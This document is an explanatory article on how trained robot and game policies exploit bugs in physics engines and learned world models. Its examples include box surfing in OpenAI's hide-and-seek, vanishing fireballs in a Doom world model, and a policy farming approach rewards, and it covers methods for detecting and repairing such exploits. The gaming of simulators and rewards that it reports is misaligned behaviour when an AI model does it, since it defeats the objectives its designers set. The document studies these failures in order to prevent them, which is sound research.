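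In the 2005 video game *NERO*, players train a team of robots that evolve during play, and can place walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggling motion that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. A bug like this can survive for a long time in a commercial product because human players have little reason to make the precise movements that trigger it.

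### A brake that was too strong to measure

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. It has to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much strain on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

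He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. In Feldt's simulator, an enormous braking force sometimes did this at the moment when the hook caught the cable. The simulator then recorded no force and no strain, and gave a perfect score to software that would have destroyed a real aircraft. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, though, and it is integers that roll over.)

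A gradual search should struggle to find this exploit, because more force makes the score worse until the number overflows. Presumably it appeared so early because a random program can easily brake far too hard.

### Hide-and-seek

A much larger experiment shows how exploits can appear long after training seems to have settled. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use.

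Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms in random places. The agents are round, and they can move, grab an object or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, at each step, the hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, and neither team gets points for using boxes or ramps.

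Both teams learned by reinforcement learning, playing against each other. As one team improved, the other faced a harder problem, and six strategies appeared in turn:

| Games played (approx.) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and jump in |
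| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort |

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts. They thought locking the ramps would be the last stage, and they would have seemed right for about 270 million more games. Then the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort.

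In the game, the "move" action applies a force directly to the agent, even when the agent isn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grab it and move, taking the box along. A real person standing on a crate can't drive it across a room by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back on the person with equal force.

Surfing, which Dharna and colleagues describe as a bug in the physics simulator, is more precisely a result of how the team defined movement. Their definition allowed a force that no real body could produce, and MuJoCo only calculated its effect, so a more accurate engine would have made no difference. Surfing is still a simulator exploit, because the simulator includes the rules that people add to the engine.

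Surfing was not clearly a failure. Baker and colleagues count it among the six stages they present as evidence of sophisticated tool use, but also list it among unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Both judgements make sense, because surfing is an impressive strategy for that game but would be useless to a real robot.

In early versions, the play area had no edge, so hiders picked up a wall or a box and ran away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders then always won, but Packt Hub says this happened rarely. People could do the same thing on an endless field, so this was a loophole in the objective rather than a flaw in the physics. The researchers added walls around the area and took 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

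Hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI says that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. This is an experienced team's judgement, but the post gives no count to support it.

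Box surfing remained possible, but the hiders countered it by locking the boxes. This reduced the damage without removing the fault, and hiders on small teams often ran out of time to lock everything. An opponent that learns can make an exploit less useful, but it can also hide that the exploit still works.

Varying the training layouts didn't prevent surfing either. Baker and colleagues saw all six strategies emerge when they placed the walls and rooms at random, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of seven boxes. Without those walls, four strategies emerged with full teams and only two with single agents. Random layouts evidently helped the agents get as far as surfing, and the rule for movement was the same in every layout.

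### Exploits as debugging

Lehman and colleagues call one benefit of these exploits "unintended debugging". The errors were in the simulators before any search began and could have distorted other results unnoticed. An exploit reveals such an error, and fixing it improves the simulator.

The best example is Feldt's brake, which led him to propose deliberately using evolution to find software bugs and to help engineers work out what they really require of a design. Other researchers later recognised this as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search methods to problems such as software testing.

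However, exploits help test software only if somebody notices them and has time to fix the errors they reveal. Feldt noticed because success came suspiciously early. The physicists who supplied the carbon model fixed one error and gave up after the second. Testing software this way can also be very slow, since box surfing took 380 million games to appear.

A search for high scores is also a poor way to find errors that *lower* the score. These errors can do harm too, by making a good policy look bad.

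### A can thrown out of its basket

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of this kind in five robot benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks for comparing policies. Earlier tools such as PhyFu search physics engines for results that break physical laws, but don't show whether an error changed a policy's score.

In one task, a robot has to put a can in a basket. A policy called LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happened between two frames.

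The team's auditing program, SIMUGUARD, records every physics step and looks for these *contact artifacts*, sudden movements that neither the robot's contact nor gravity can explain. It does this in three stages:

1. It picks out an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second and has just changed velocity sharply. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly freely or stay in violent contact with its container.
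2. It rules out falling. An object that drops by a height $\Delta z$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so the program keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. After a drop of 10 centimetres, for example, the object would have to exceed about 2.1 metres per second.
3. It rules out indirect pushes. If the robot shoves a basket, the bread inside moves too, so the program discards the event unless the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

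SIMUGUARD can then replay the episode exactly and change one engine setting just before the artifact. In the main test, Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which the engine could push the object out of an overlap to 1 metre per second. The robot repeated its recorded actions, and the benchmark scored the result again.

LingBot-VA made 260 attempts at five tasks with thin-walled containers and failed 44 of them. Forty of the failures contained an artifact, and 21 of those became successes in the replay. Nineteen successful attempts also contained an artifact, since a can that flies into the air sometimes lands back in the basket, and 10 of those became failures. On this evidence, the artifact changed the outcome of 31 of the 260 attempts, or about 12%. The success rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3% because the 10 new failures offset 10 of the 21 new successes.

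The same limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact, so the limit itself probably didn't cause these reversals. The replay is an imperfect test, though, because after an artifact the robot repeats actions it originally chose in response to a flying can.

Poor placement by the policy doesn't explain the failures either. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations use the exact position of every object, yet 22 of them failed on the can task. Sixteen of these failures contained an ejection, and 13 became successes with the speed limit.

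### A threshold in the wrong place

Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can to a single number in PhysX, the physics engine this benchmark uses. When the artifact occurred in the can task, PhysX typically reported that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the basket wall. In the episodes the team examined closely, the two pieces were actually about 15 millimetres apart.

To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX constructs triangles from their corners. A triangle $abc$ that is almost flat causes numerical trouble, so the engine treats it as a line if

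$$\left|\,\vec{ab} \times \vec{ac}\,\right|^2 \le 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, and $2^{-23}$ is the relative rounding error of the numbers that PhysX uses. That sounds tiny. But for a right-angled triangle with two equal short sides $s$, the left side is $s^4$, so the engine ignores the triangle's area whenever $s$ is below about 19 millimetres. Small pieces of a thin basket wall fall under this limit, and the engine can then get the distance badly wrong.

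A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of $2^{-46}$, which lowers the limit for $s$ to about a third of a millimetre. This change removed all 20 false contacts that the team checked. In new attempts at the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, up from 89, with no artifacts. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

The speed limit treated only the symptom and worked less well. When Zhou and colleagues kept it on for entire attempts, LingBot-VA's success rate on one of the basket tasks fell from 90% to 50%. The limit prevented the violent ejections but also changed the contacts that the task needs.

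The harm also depends on how quickly an engine removes an overlap. PhysX normally does so within one step, while MuJoCo takes several. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 overlapping positions with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%, although a faster contact setting raised MuJoCo's figure to 42%. But slower correction lets bodies sink into each other for longer, which may be how OpenAI's hiding agents, which also ran in MuJoCo, pushed a ramp through a wall.

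Artifacts had much less effect elsewhere. They appeared in 7 of 700 episodes on the two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, and on RoboLab, which uses PhysX, removing the confirmed ones raised two policies' success rates by less than half a percentage point. SIMUGUARD's warnings also need checking. Engineers confirmed 37 of 40 warnings on the can task, but only about 30% of those they checked on two other benchmarks.

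The policies in this study were already trained, so none of them was exploiting the engine. If someone trained a new policy with the faulty threshold, it would lose points for some good placements and might learn to keep objects away from thin walls. Its score would then recover, and the bug would be harder to find because the policy no longer triggered it.

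## When the simulator is itself learned

A *world model* is a simulator that a learning algorithm produces from recordings. It is usually a neural network that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what happens next. Engineers could stop the flying can by changing one number in PhysX, but a world model has no such number to change.

World models are attractive for simulating things that nobody can describe well with equations. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a bag of gravel, the pull-tab of a drinks can and a T-shirt that a robot has to fold. Dharna and colleagues note that a learned model can also run faster than many ordinary training environments.

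### Training a policy inside a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration with the video game Doom. In their task, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They trained the policy in five steps:

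1. An agent pressed buttons at random for 10,000 games while a program recorded every image and action.
2. One neural network learned to compress each image into a code of 64 numbers, $z_t$, from which it could roughly redraw the image.
3. A second network learned to predict the next code and whether the player would die, $P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. Here $a_t$ is the action, $d_{t+1}$ records a death and $h_t$ is the network's memory of the game so far.
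4. The second network then replaced the game. The program gave it an action, drew a next code at random from its prediction, and used that code as the starting point for the next prediction.
5. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the policy, a set of 1,088 numbers, that survived longest in this imitation of Doom.

Ha and Schmidhuber then ran the policy in the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 steps on average. It had trained only in the imitation, which couldn't keep the number of monsters right.

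### Fireballs that never formed

The first attempts went worse because the policy exploited the simulator. In some simulated games, it found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the policy reaching situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model was wrong. They also point out that the policy received $h_t$, the network's memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables. This access makes it easier to find actions that push that memory into a harmless state.

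Their remedy was to make the model noisier. The second network predicts a mixture of several possible outcomes, such as "the monster fires" and "the monster doesn't fire", each with a weight $w_k$. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, changes these weights. In its usual form it replaces them with

$$w_k(\tau) = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}},$$

and it also spreads out each outcome more widely as $\tau$ rises. Suppose the network gives a fireball a 10% chance. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%, and at 1.15 it rises to about 13%. At 0.5 it falls to about 1.2%, and at 0.1 to less than one in three billion.

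Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two policies with nearly perfect simulated scores. But the lowest temperature is a poor example of exploitation. The monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the player does, so every policy looks perfect and evolution has no basis for favouring one over another.

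At a temperature of 1.00, the model uses exactly the probabilities it learned, so it should be the most faithful version. Yet training at 1.15, which is slightly less faithful, gave a better policy, presumably because an exploit needs a precise series of events that noise disrupts. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. At 1.30, the simulated game was too hard to learn much from. Only the scores in the last column, which required playing the real game, showed which temperature was best.

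### Errors where the data ran out

A physics engine applies the same equations everywhere, including to movements nobody has recorded, but a world model is learned only from recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber's random player survived for about 210 steps on average, so their model's training data included little of what happens late in a long game.

Selection for high scores makes this worse. Suppose that a world model's error for a behaviour has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded examples of it, and that 200 equally good behaviours are being compared. Half have 10,000 examples each and half have only four. As in the earlier calculation, the largest overestimate among 100 behaviours is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is 0.025 for the familiar behaviours and 1.25 for the rare ones. The highest-scoring behaviour will therefore almost always be a rare one.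 Real networks don't follow such a neat formula, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied these errors in a model with 350 million parameters, trained on video from 200 simulated tasks. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. In one kind, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. In another, it ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. In a third, the scene breaks down over several steps, as when the ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang trace all three to gaps in the data. They found that the errors were concentrated at the edges of the recorded positions, where there were few examples.

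### A box that jumped into the hand

Amigo and colleagues found a robotics equivalent of the vanishing fireballs. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their world model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, first learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving about and handling things without a fixed task. A second network rewarded images that looked like those in successful demonstrations. The policy trained entirely inside the world model.

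It found at least two exploits. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

To repair the model, the team ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box stayed put. They added the recordings to the data, trained the world model a little further (*fine-tuning*) and looked for exploits again. Seven rounds produced 4.4 hours of new data. This method collects data efficiently because the policy already reaches the situations where the model is wrong. People also explored the model with a virtual-reality headset to find regions that behaved oddly.

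The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations and 1 for a policy trained in the same world model with Proximal Policy Optimization. These results show that the whole method works, but not how much the repair contributed. Amigo and colleagues show the repair's effect only through image sequences from before and after it. They don't report a success rate for a policy trained before the repair, or compare the repair with 4.4 more hours of ordinary play.

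The same project ran into a loophole in its objective. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal, earning a reward of 1 for each approach to the cube and 10 for getting it into the goal. One policy, trained with short episodes, learned to collect the smaller reward by approaching the cube and backing away again and again. Better predictions would not have helped. Doubling the episode length let the team train a usable policy.

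### Missed grasps that succeeded

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports numbers from before and after a similar repair. Its planner is a network that revises a sequence of 25 actions eight times. After each revision, a world model predicts where the actions lead, and another network estimates how many steps would remain to the goal. The task is to move a cube with a simulated robot arm, so a physics engine stands in for the real world.

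When Sommer and Schilling looked at the failures, they found that one of their two world models, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed it. A better search can't fix this, because the plan already scores very well under the model.

The researchers ran the planner for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results with the original data, fine-tuned the world model and retrained the planner. Failures fell from 7.3% to 5.0% with LeWorldModel and from 14.7% to 6.7% with the other model, PLDM. An arm that does nothing fails only 44% of the time on this test, so these gains were harder to achieve than they look.

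A second round did not always help. On the episodes that Sommer and Schilling used to choose between versions, LeWorldModel's success rate was 93.0% after one round and 92.75% after two, while PLDM's rose from 83.25% to 90.33%. They write that the repair reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that the question of when exploitation recurs "remains open". On a physical robot, each round would have required 3,600 real attempts.

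### Success whatever the robot does

Robot recordings mostly show people doing a task correctly, which leaves a particular gap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, state it as a short proof. Suppose that each situation $x$ in the data appears with only one action, $\pi(x)$. Then for any model $f(x,a)$ there is another,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

that ignores the action and fits the data exactly as well. Nothing in such data teaches a model what a different action would have done. A network may still pick this up from related situations, but it doesn't have to.

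Xu and colleagues tested a released robot model that gives each sequence of actions a value, where a value above 0.5 counts as predicted success. After being fine-tuned on the official data, the model predicted success for 80% of 484 sequences that had failed. Its values averaged 0.602 for failures and 0.605 for successes, so they barely distinguished the two.

Their repair starts from a successful demonstration and changes the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or letting go early. They run the altered version to see whether it fails, then train the model on both the failures and the attempts that still succeeded. Predicted success on the failed sequences dropped to 30%, but the share of successful sequences wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%.

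In a shorter experiment, they compared this with simply collecting new failures from a robot policy. Each of the two new datasets had 140 failures and the same 580 successes:

| Training data | Average value, failed actions | Average value, successful actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

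An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so the model sees two outcomes from the same situation. That probably helps, although Xu and colleagues note that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The result doesn't contradict Amigo and colleagues' repair, because these fresh failures came from ordinary attempts at the tasks, whereas Amigo's team used a policy trained to score highly inside the faulty model.

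The repair also worked on a physical arm that picked up a cup. When the model had trained only on successful demonstrations, 27 of 30 predictions for failed actions looked like successes, according to a measure based on image similarity. After the repair, 10 of 30 did.

Lower optimism alone does not show that a model predicts accurately. On one group of simulated tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. Better prediction also did not make the robots more capable. Their average task success was 96.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 96.55% with the repair.

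### Penalties for doubtful predictions

Instead of correcting the model, designers can discourage the policy from relying on its doubtful parts. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the reward $r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which the model's error could inflate the score, a policy's penalised score can't exceed its true score. An exploit then stops paying.

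The penalty makes the learner cautious about everything unfamiliar, so it can suppress a valid discovery as easily as an exploit. The guarantee also depends on $u$, which is itself an estimate.

One common estimate comes from an *ensemble*, several world models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. Training and running five models takes roughly five times as much computation as one. The models can also share an error. If no recording shows a missed grasp, all five may predict that the cube moves with the gripper even when the grasp misses.

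Amigo and colleagues saw a related problem within single models. They ran each model eight times from the same starting point and compared the spread of its predictions with their error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for the large model but 0.275 for a much smaller model, which they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained using only the small model failed every real-world attempt at all three tasks.

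Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to recognise hallucinations. They had a world model predict video for recorded actions, compared it with the real video, and taught the network to estimate the mismatch, $H$, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training the reward became

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

On three groups of simulated tasks, the average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 48.7% before this training and 60.9% with the best rival method. On a real G1 robot, success rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. The best penalty strength, $\alpha$, varied between tasks. If it is too high, training discards useful experience, and if it is too low, hallucinations still affect training.

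The way the method compares attempts leaves another opening. It takes a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight attempts earn nothing and the eighth earns $\hat R$ through a hallucinated success. The eighth attempt's advantage is then

$$\frac{\hat R - \hat R/8}{\hat R/\sqrt 8} = \frac{7}{\sqrt 8} \approx 2.5,$$

however small $\hat R$ is, provided it isn't zero. In this case the penalty cancels out completely. It matters only when the group also contains a more trustworthy success to compare with.

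### Shorter rollouts and better coverage

Designers can also start each simulated run, or *rollout*, from a real recorded situation and stop it after a few steps, so that the model's errors have less time to grow. If each step enlarges an existing error by 10%, the error grows 1.6-fold in 5 steps but about 450-fold in 64. However, many tasks give a reward only at the end, so a critic has to estimate the reward beyond the cutoff, and the policy can exploit the critic's errors instead. Short rollouts also don't stop the policy from exploiting a mistake the model makes in a single step. Sommer and Schilling's planner looked only 25 actions ahead and kept its actions within the normal range of the demonstrations, but it still exploited the missed grasps.

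*MEND* (2026) proposes correcting a world model's predictions as it makes them. The model divides the scene into patches, and the method adjusts only those that a detector flags as suspicious. Alternatively, it saves the flagged predictions for later fine-tuning. Immediate correction seems least useful against the most harmful exploits, because an image of a box in a robot's hand looks ordinary even when the model is wrong about how the box got there.

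Hansen and Wang are more hopeful. If hallucinations come from gaps in the data, then signals inside the model should reveal the gaps, and new data should close them. One of their three signals turns a predicted code $\hat z$ into an image and back again:

$$u_r = \left\|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\right\|.$$

The first signal is whether a code is recovered after the round trip. If it isn't, it probably describes a scene unlike any in training. The second signal measures how much repeated predictions for the same action disagree, and the third measures how much a prediction fluctuates while the network refines it. After correcting for how much was moving in the scene, all three tracked the model's real errors on about 9,000 sequences kept out of training.

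Hansen and Wang then used the signals to reward the agent for seeking out situations where the model's predictions were doubtful. The agent tries candidate action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted hallucination, and carries it out in the actual environment to record what happens. With as few as 50 such recordings, the model adapted to environments it had not been trained on. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a similar reward in 2018, for visiting places where the model predicts badly.

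Hansen and Wang's results are good evidence that gaps in the data cause much of the trouble, but weaker evidence that the trouble is preventable. Their test sequences came from existing recordings, and a policy trained to exploit the model might find errors that none of the three signals detects. Nobody can record every action in every situation, but a team can cover the situations that its own policy reaches, which is why Amigo's team had to alternate between training and recording.

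### Testing a learned simulator

Accuracy on recordings the model hasn't seen is the obvious test of a world model, but a poor guide to how well it will work for training a policy. Suppose a model is wrong about one recorded situation in 10,000. Its average test score will be excellent, but a policy that learns to reach that situation every time will get a false result every time. An error may also change only a few pixels yet determine whether the task succeeds, as when a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left.

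Xu and colleagues' proof implies that a model that ignores actions can also pass the test. Hansen and Wang check for this by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the predictions get no worse, the model wasn't using the actions.

Even perfect prediction isn't always enough. Many planners choose the plan whose predicted final code lies closest to the code of the goal. Sommer and Schilling prove that accuracy doesn't make this distance meaningful. Let $E$ be the function that encodes a situation and $h$ the function that predicts the next code, and suppose both are exact. For any invertible matrix $A$, define

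$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z,a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z,\,a).$$

The new model also predicts perfectly, because the two changes cancel. But $A$ can stretch the codes in one direction, so a goal that was nearer than another can become the farther one. Two models that both predict perfectly can therefore rank the same goals in opposite orders. In a two-room maze, one standard planner using LeWorldModel reached distant goals 13% of the time with this distance and 73% of the time with a learned estimate of the remaining steps. The same change brought no improvement with PLDM.

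A more relevant test is *policy ranking*, in which researchers run several policies both in the model and in reality and check whether the order agrees. Ha and Schmidhuber's five policies would have failed badly, since eight of the ten possible pairs swap order between the simulated and real scores. However, each policy had its own temperature, so this isn't a clean test of one simulator. Ranking needs real trials for every policy and covers only the policies included in the test. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repair improves the ranking.

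Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe for training them. Ranking compares only a few policies, whereas training may search through millions.

In the closest test of that use, which is adversarial, a team trains a policy to get the highest score it can inside the model, then runs it on the real machine and measures the reality gap. Amigo and colleagues did much of this in their repair rounds, although they used the results to collect data rather than to report a number. Almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable in theory, so the useful results are the size of the gap and how much training it took to produce. A small gap is encouraging, but a longer search or a different algorithm might still find an exploit that the first search missed.

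## Moving a policy from simulation to a real machine

A policy can score highly in a physics engine or a world model and still fail on a robot, so a simulated score is only a prediction. *Sim-to-real transfer* means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a real machine, which tests that prediction. The reality gap is the difference between the policy's score in simulation and its score on the real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* calls this difference the *performance gap* and uses "reality gap" for the simulator errors that cause it. A policy can transfer well from a simulator with many errors, as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on them. Engineers therefore try to correct the errors they can measure and train the policy to tolerate the rest.

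### Sources of the reality gap

The following table combines causes and symptoms from *The Reality Gap in Robotics* and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Source | Example of an error | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wrong friction or mass, parts that never bend | The robot slips, jams or overshoots |
| Sensing | Wrong camera position, no glare or shiny surfaces | The robot makes the right movement in the wrong place |
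| Actuation and delay | Motors that respond instantly | The robot jerks or becomes unstable, especially at speed |
| Untrained situations | Objects and layouts missing from training | Failures cluster on new objects or layouts |
| Success measure | A rule that counts bad attempts as good | Attempts that count as successes in simulation fail in reality |

A simulator's dynamics can be wrong because a parameter has the wrong value or because a mechanism is missing. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, note that simulators tend to set friction too low, so the policy's motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. Simulators also usually leave out the battery. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load, so a real robot that accelerates hard has less torque available than the simulated one.

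Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to every sensor reading. A real depth camera's errors depend on distance, surface and lighting, and can persist from one image to the next. A policy that learned in simulation to average out independent errors can't remove these persistent ones the same way.

Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque at once. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter commands in ways that the robot's owner can't inspect. Delay does more harm at high speed. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres during an unmodelled delay of 20 milliseconds.

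Any of these errors, even a small one early on, can put the robot in a situation it never encountered in training. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the mistakes build up.

More accurate physics in the simulator won't fix a wrong success measure. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. A policy that learns to place parts at the right depth in a way that would not hold has found an objective loophole.

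Different sources can produce the same symptom. If a gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, the camera may be out of position or the arm may be slow to respond. To find out, engineers can record the commands from a real attempt, replay them in the simulator and compare the motion over $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2,$$

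where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$. The replay doesn't use the camera, so a large error points to the motors or the physics, and a small one makes the camera the likelier culprit.

### Exploits and ordinary inaccuracy

If a simulated floor is too slippery, an ordinary walking gait trained on it may stumble on a real floor, and a gait that slides on the robot's belly will stop altogether. Both gaits have a large reality gap, but the walking gait may need only a small adjustment because it worked despite the slipperiness. The sliding gait depended on the slipperiness, so it is not worth adjusting. The team has to correct the simulated floor or penalize sliding, and then train again.

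The perfect-simulator test can't separate a sensible gait adapted to the wrong friction from a sliding gait that exploits it, because both score badly once the friction is right. Making the error worse on purpose may help. On an even more slippery floor, the sensible gait should do worse, since it adapted to a less slippery one, while the sliding gait should go faster. This check will miss an exploit that works only when the error is one exact size.

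Another check is to compare the learned policy with one that wasn't optimised in the simulator, running both in simulation and on the robot. If a hand-designed gait drops from 0.30 metres per second in simulation to 0.27 on the robot, and a learned one drops from 0.50 to 0.20, general inaccuracy in the simulator may explain only about 0.03 metres per second of the learned gait's 0.30 loss. The random walk in Hasselmann and colleagues' swarm experiments provided the same kind of evidence. A larger drop doesn't prove that the learned gait exploits the simulator, because a fast gait can be more sensitive to delay than a slow one.

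Instead of training a learned simulator for average accuracy, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training it against an opponent:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\right|.$$

The opponent looks for the policy $\pi$ whose score differs most between the real system $M$ and the simulator $\hat M$, and the simulator's learning algorithm then reduces that difference. In Dann and colleagues' experiments on control tasks, this method cut prediction errors in the regions that matter to policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method would be harder to use on a physical robot, because someone would have to run the policies whose scores the simulator predicts least accurately, and some of them could damage the machine.

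### Minimal simulations

In 1995, Nick Jakobi and colleagues found a much simpler defence, which was to add random noise to a controller's sensors and motors while it evolved in simulation. In a 2021 review, Muratore and colleagues call the result arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics.

Jakobi developed this into the idea of a *minimal simulation*, which models only the few features that the behaviour needs and adds noise to whatever the controller must not rely on. Suppose a robot has to follow a corridor. The simulation only has to model roughly how the distance sensors respond to a nearby wall. It may predict their readings in corners very badly, so the designer replaces those readings with random numbers that change from trial to trial. A controller that steers by a particular corner reading now succeeds in some trials and crashes in others, so evolution selects against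 it.

The arithmetic behind this applies to randomization in general. Suppose that a trick gains $G$ points over ordinary behaviour when it works and loses $L$ points when it doesn't, and that it works in a fraction $p$ of the trials. It pays on average only if

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

Noise in the simulation protects a policy from relying on the wrong thing only if failures lower its score. A trick that gains 10 points when it works and loses 5 when it fails has to work in more than a third of trials to raise the average score. If failure loses no points, the trick raises the average even if it works only one time in a hundred.

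In a passage quoted by the review, Jakobi hypothesised in 1997 that controllers that are reliably fit in such a noisy simulation will transfer to reality, no matter "how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulation is. The argument for this is sound. If the noise covers every feature that the simulator gets wrong and the controller still works, it can't be relying on any of those features. But the designer has to know which features those are. Karl Sims, for example, had no reason to add noise to the conservation of energy before his simulated swimmers exploited the time step to gain speed.

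### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization* trains a policy across many simulators whose parameters, such as mass, friction and delay, are drawn at random. It varies the simulated physics, whereas Jakobi's early method disturbed what the controller sensed and did, but both methods work against exploits in the same way. For example, a trick that works only with a friction coefficient between 0.30 and 0.32 will work in about 2% of simulators whose coefficients range from 0.2 to 1.2.

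Programs usually draw the parameters once, at the start of each episode. The 2021 review uses a stack of cubes to show why. If each cube's size changed at every step while its position stayed the same, neighbouring cubes would lose contact or overlap, and the stack would move by itself. Other quantities do need to change during an episode. *Physical AI* recommends drawing each parameter as often as it changes in reality, so that sensor noise varies with every reading while an object's mass stays fixed for the whole episode.

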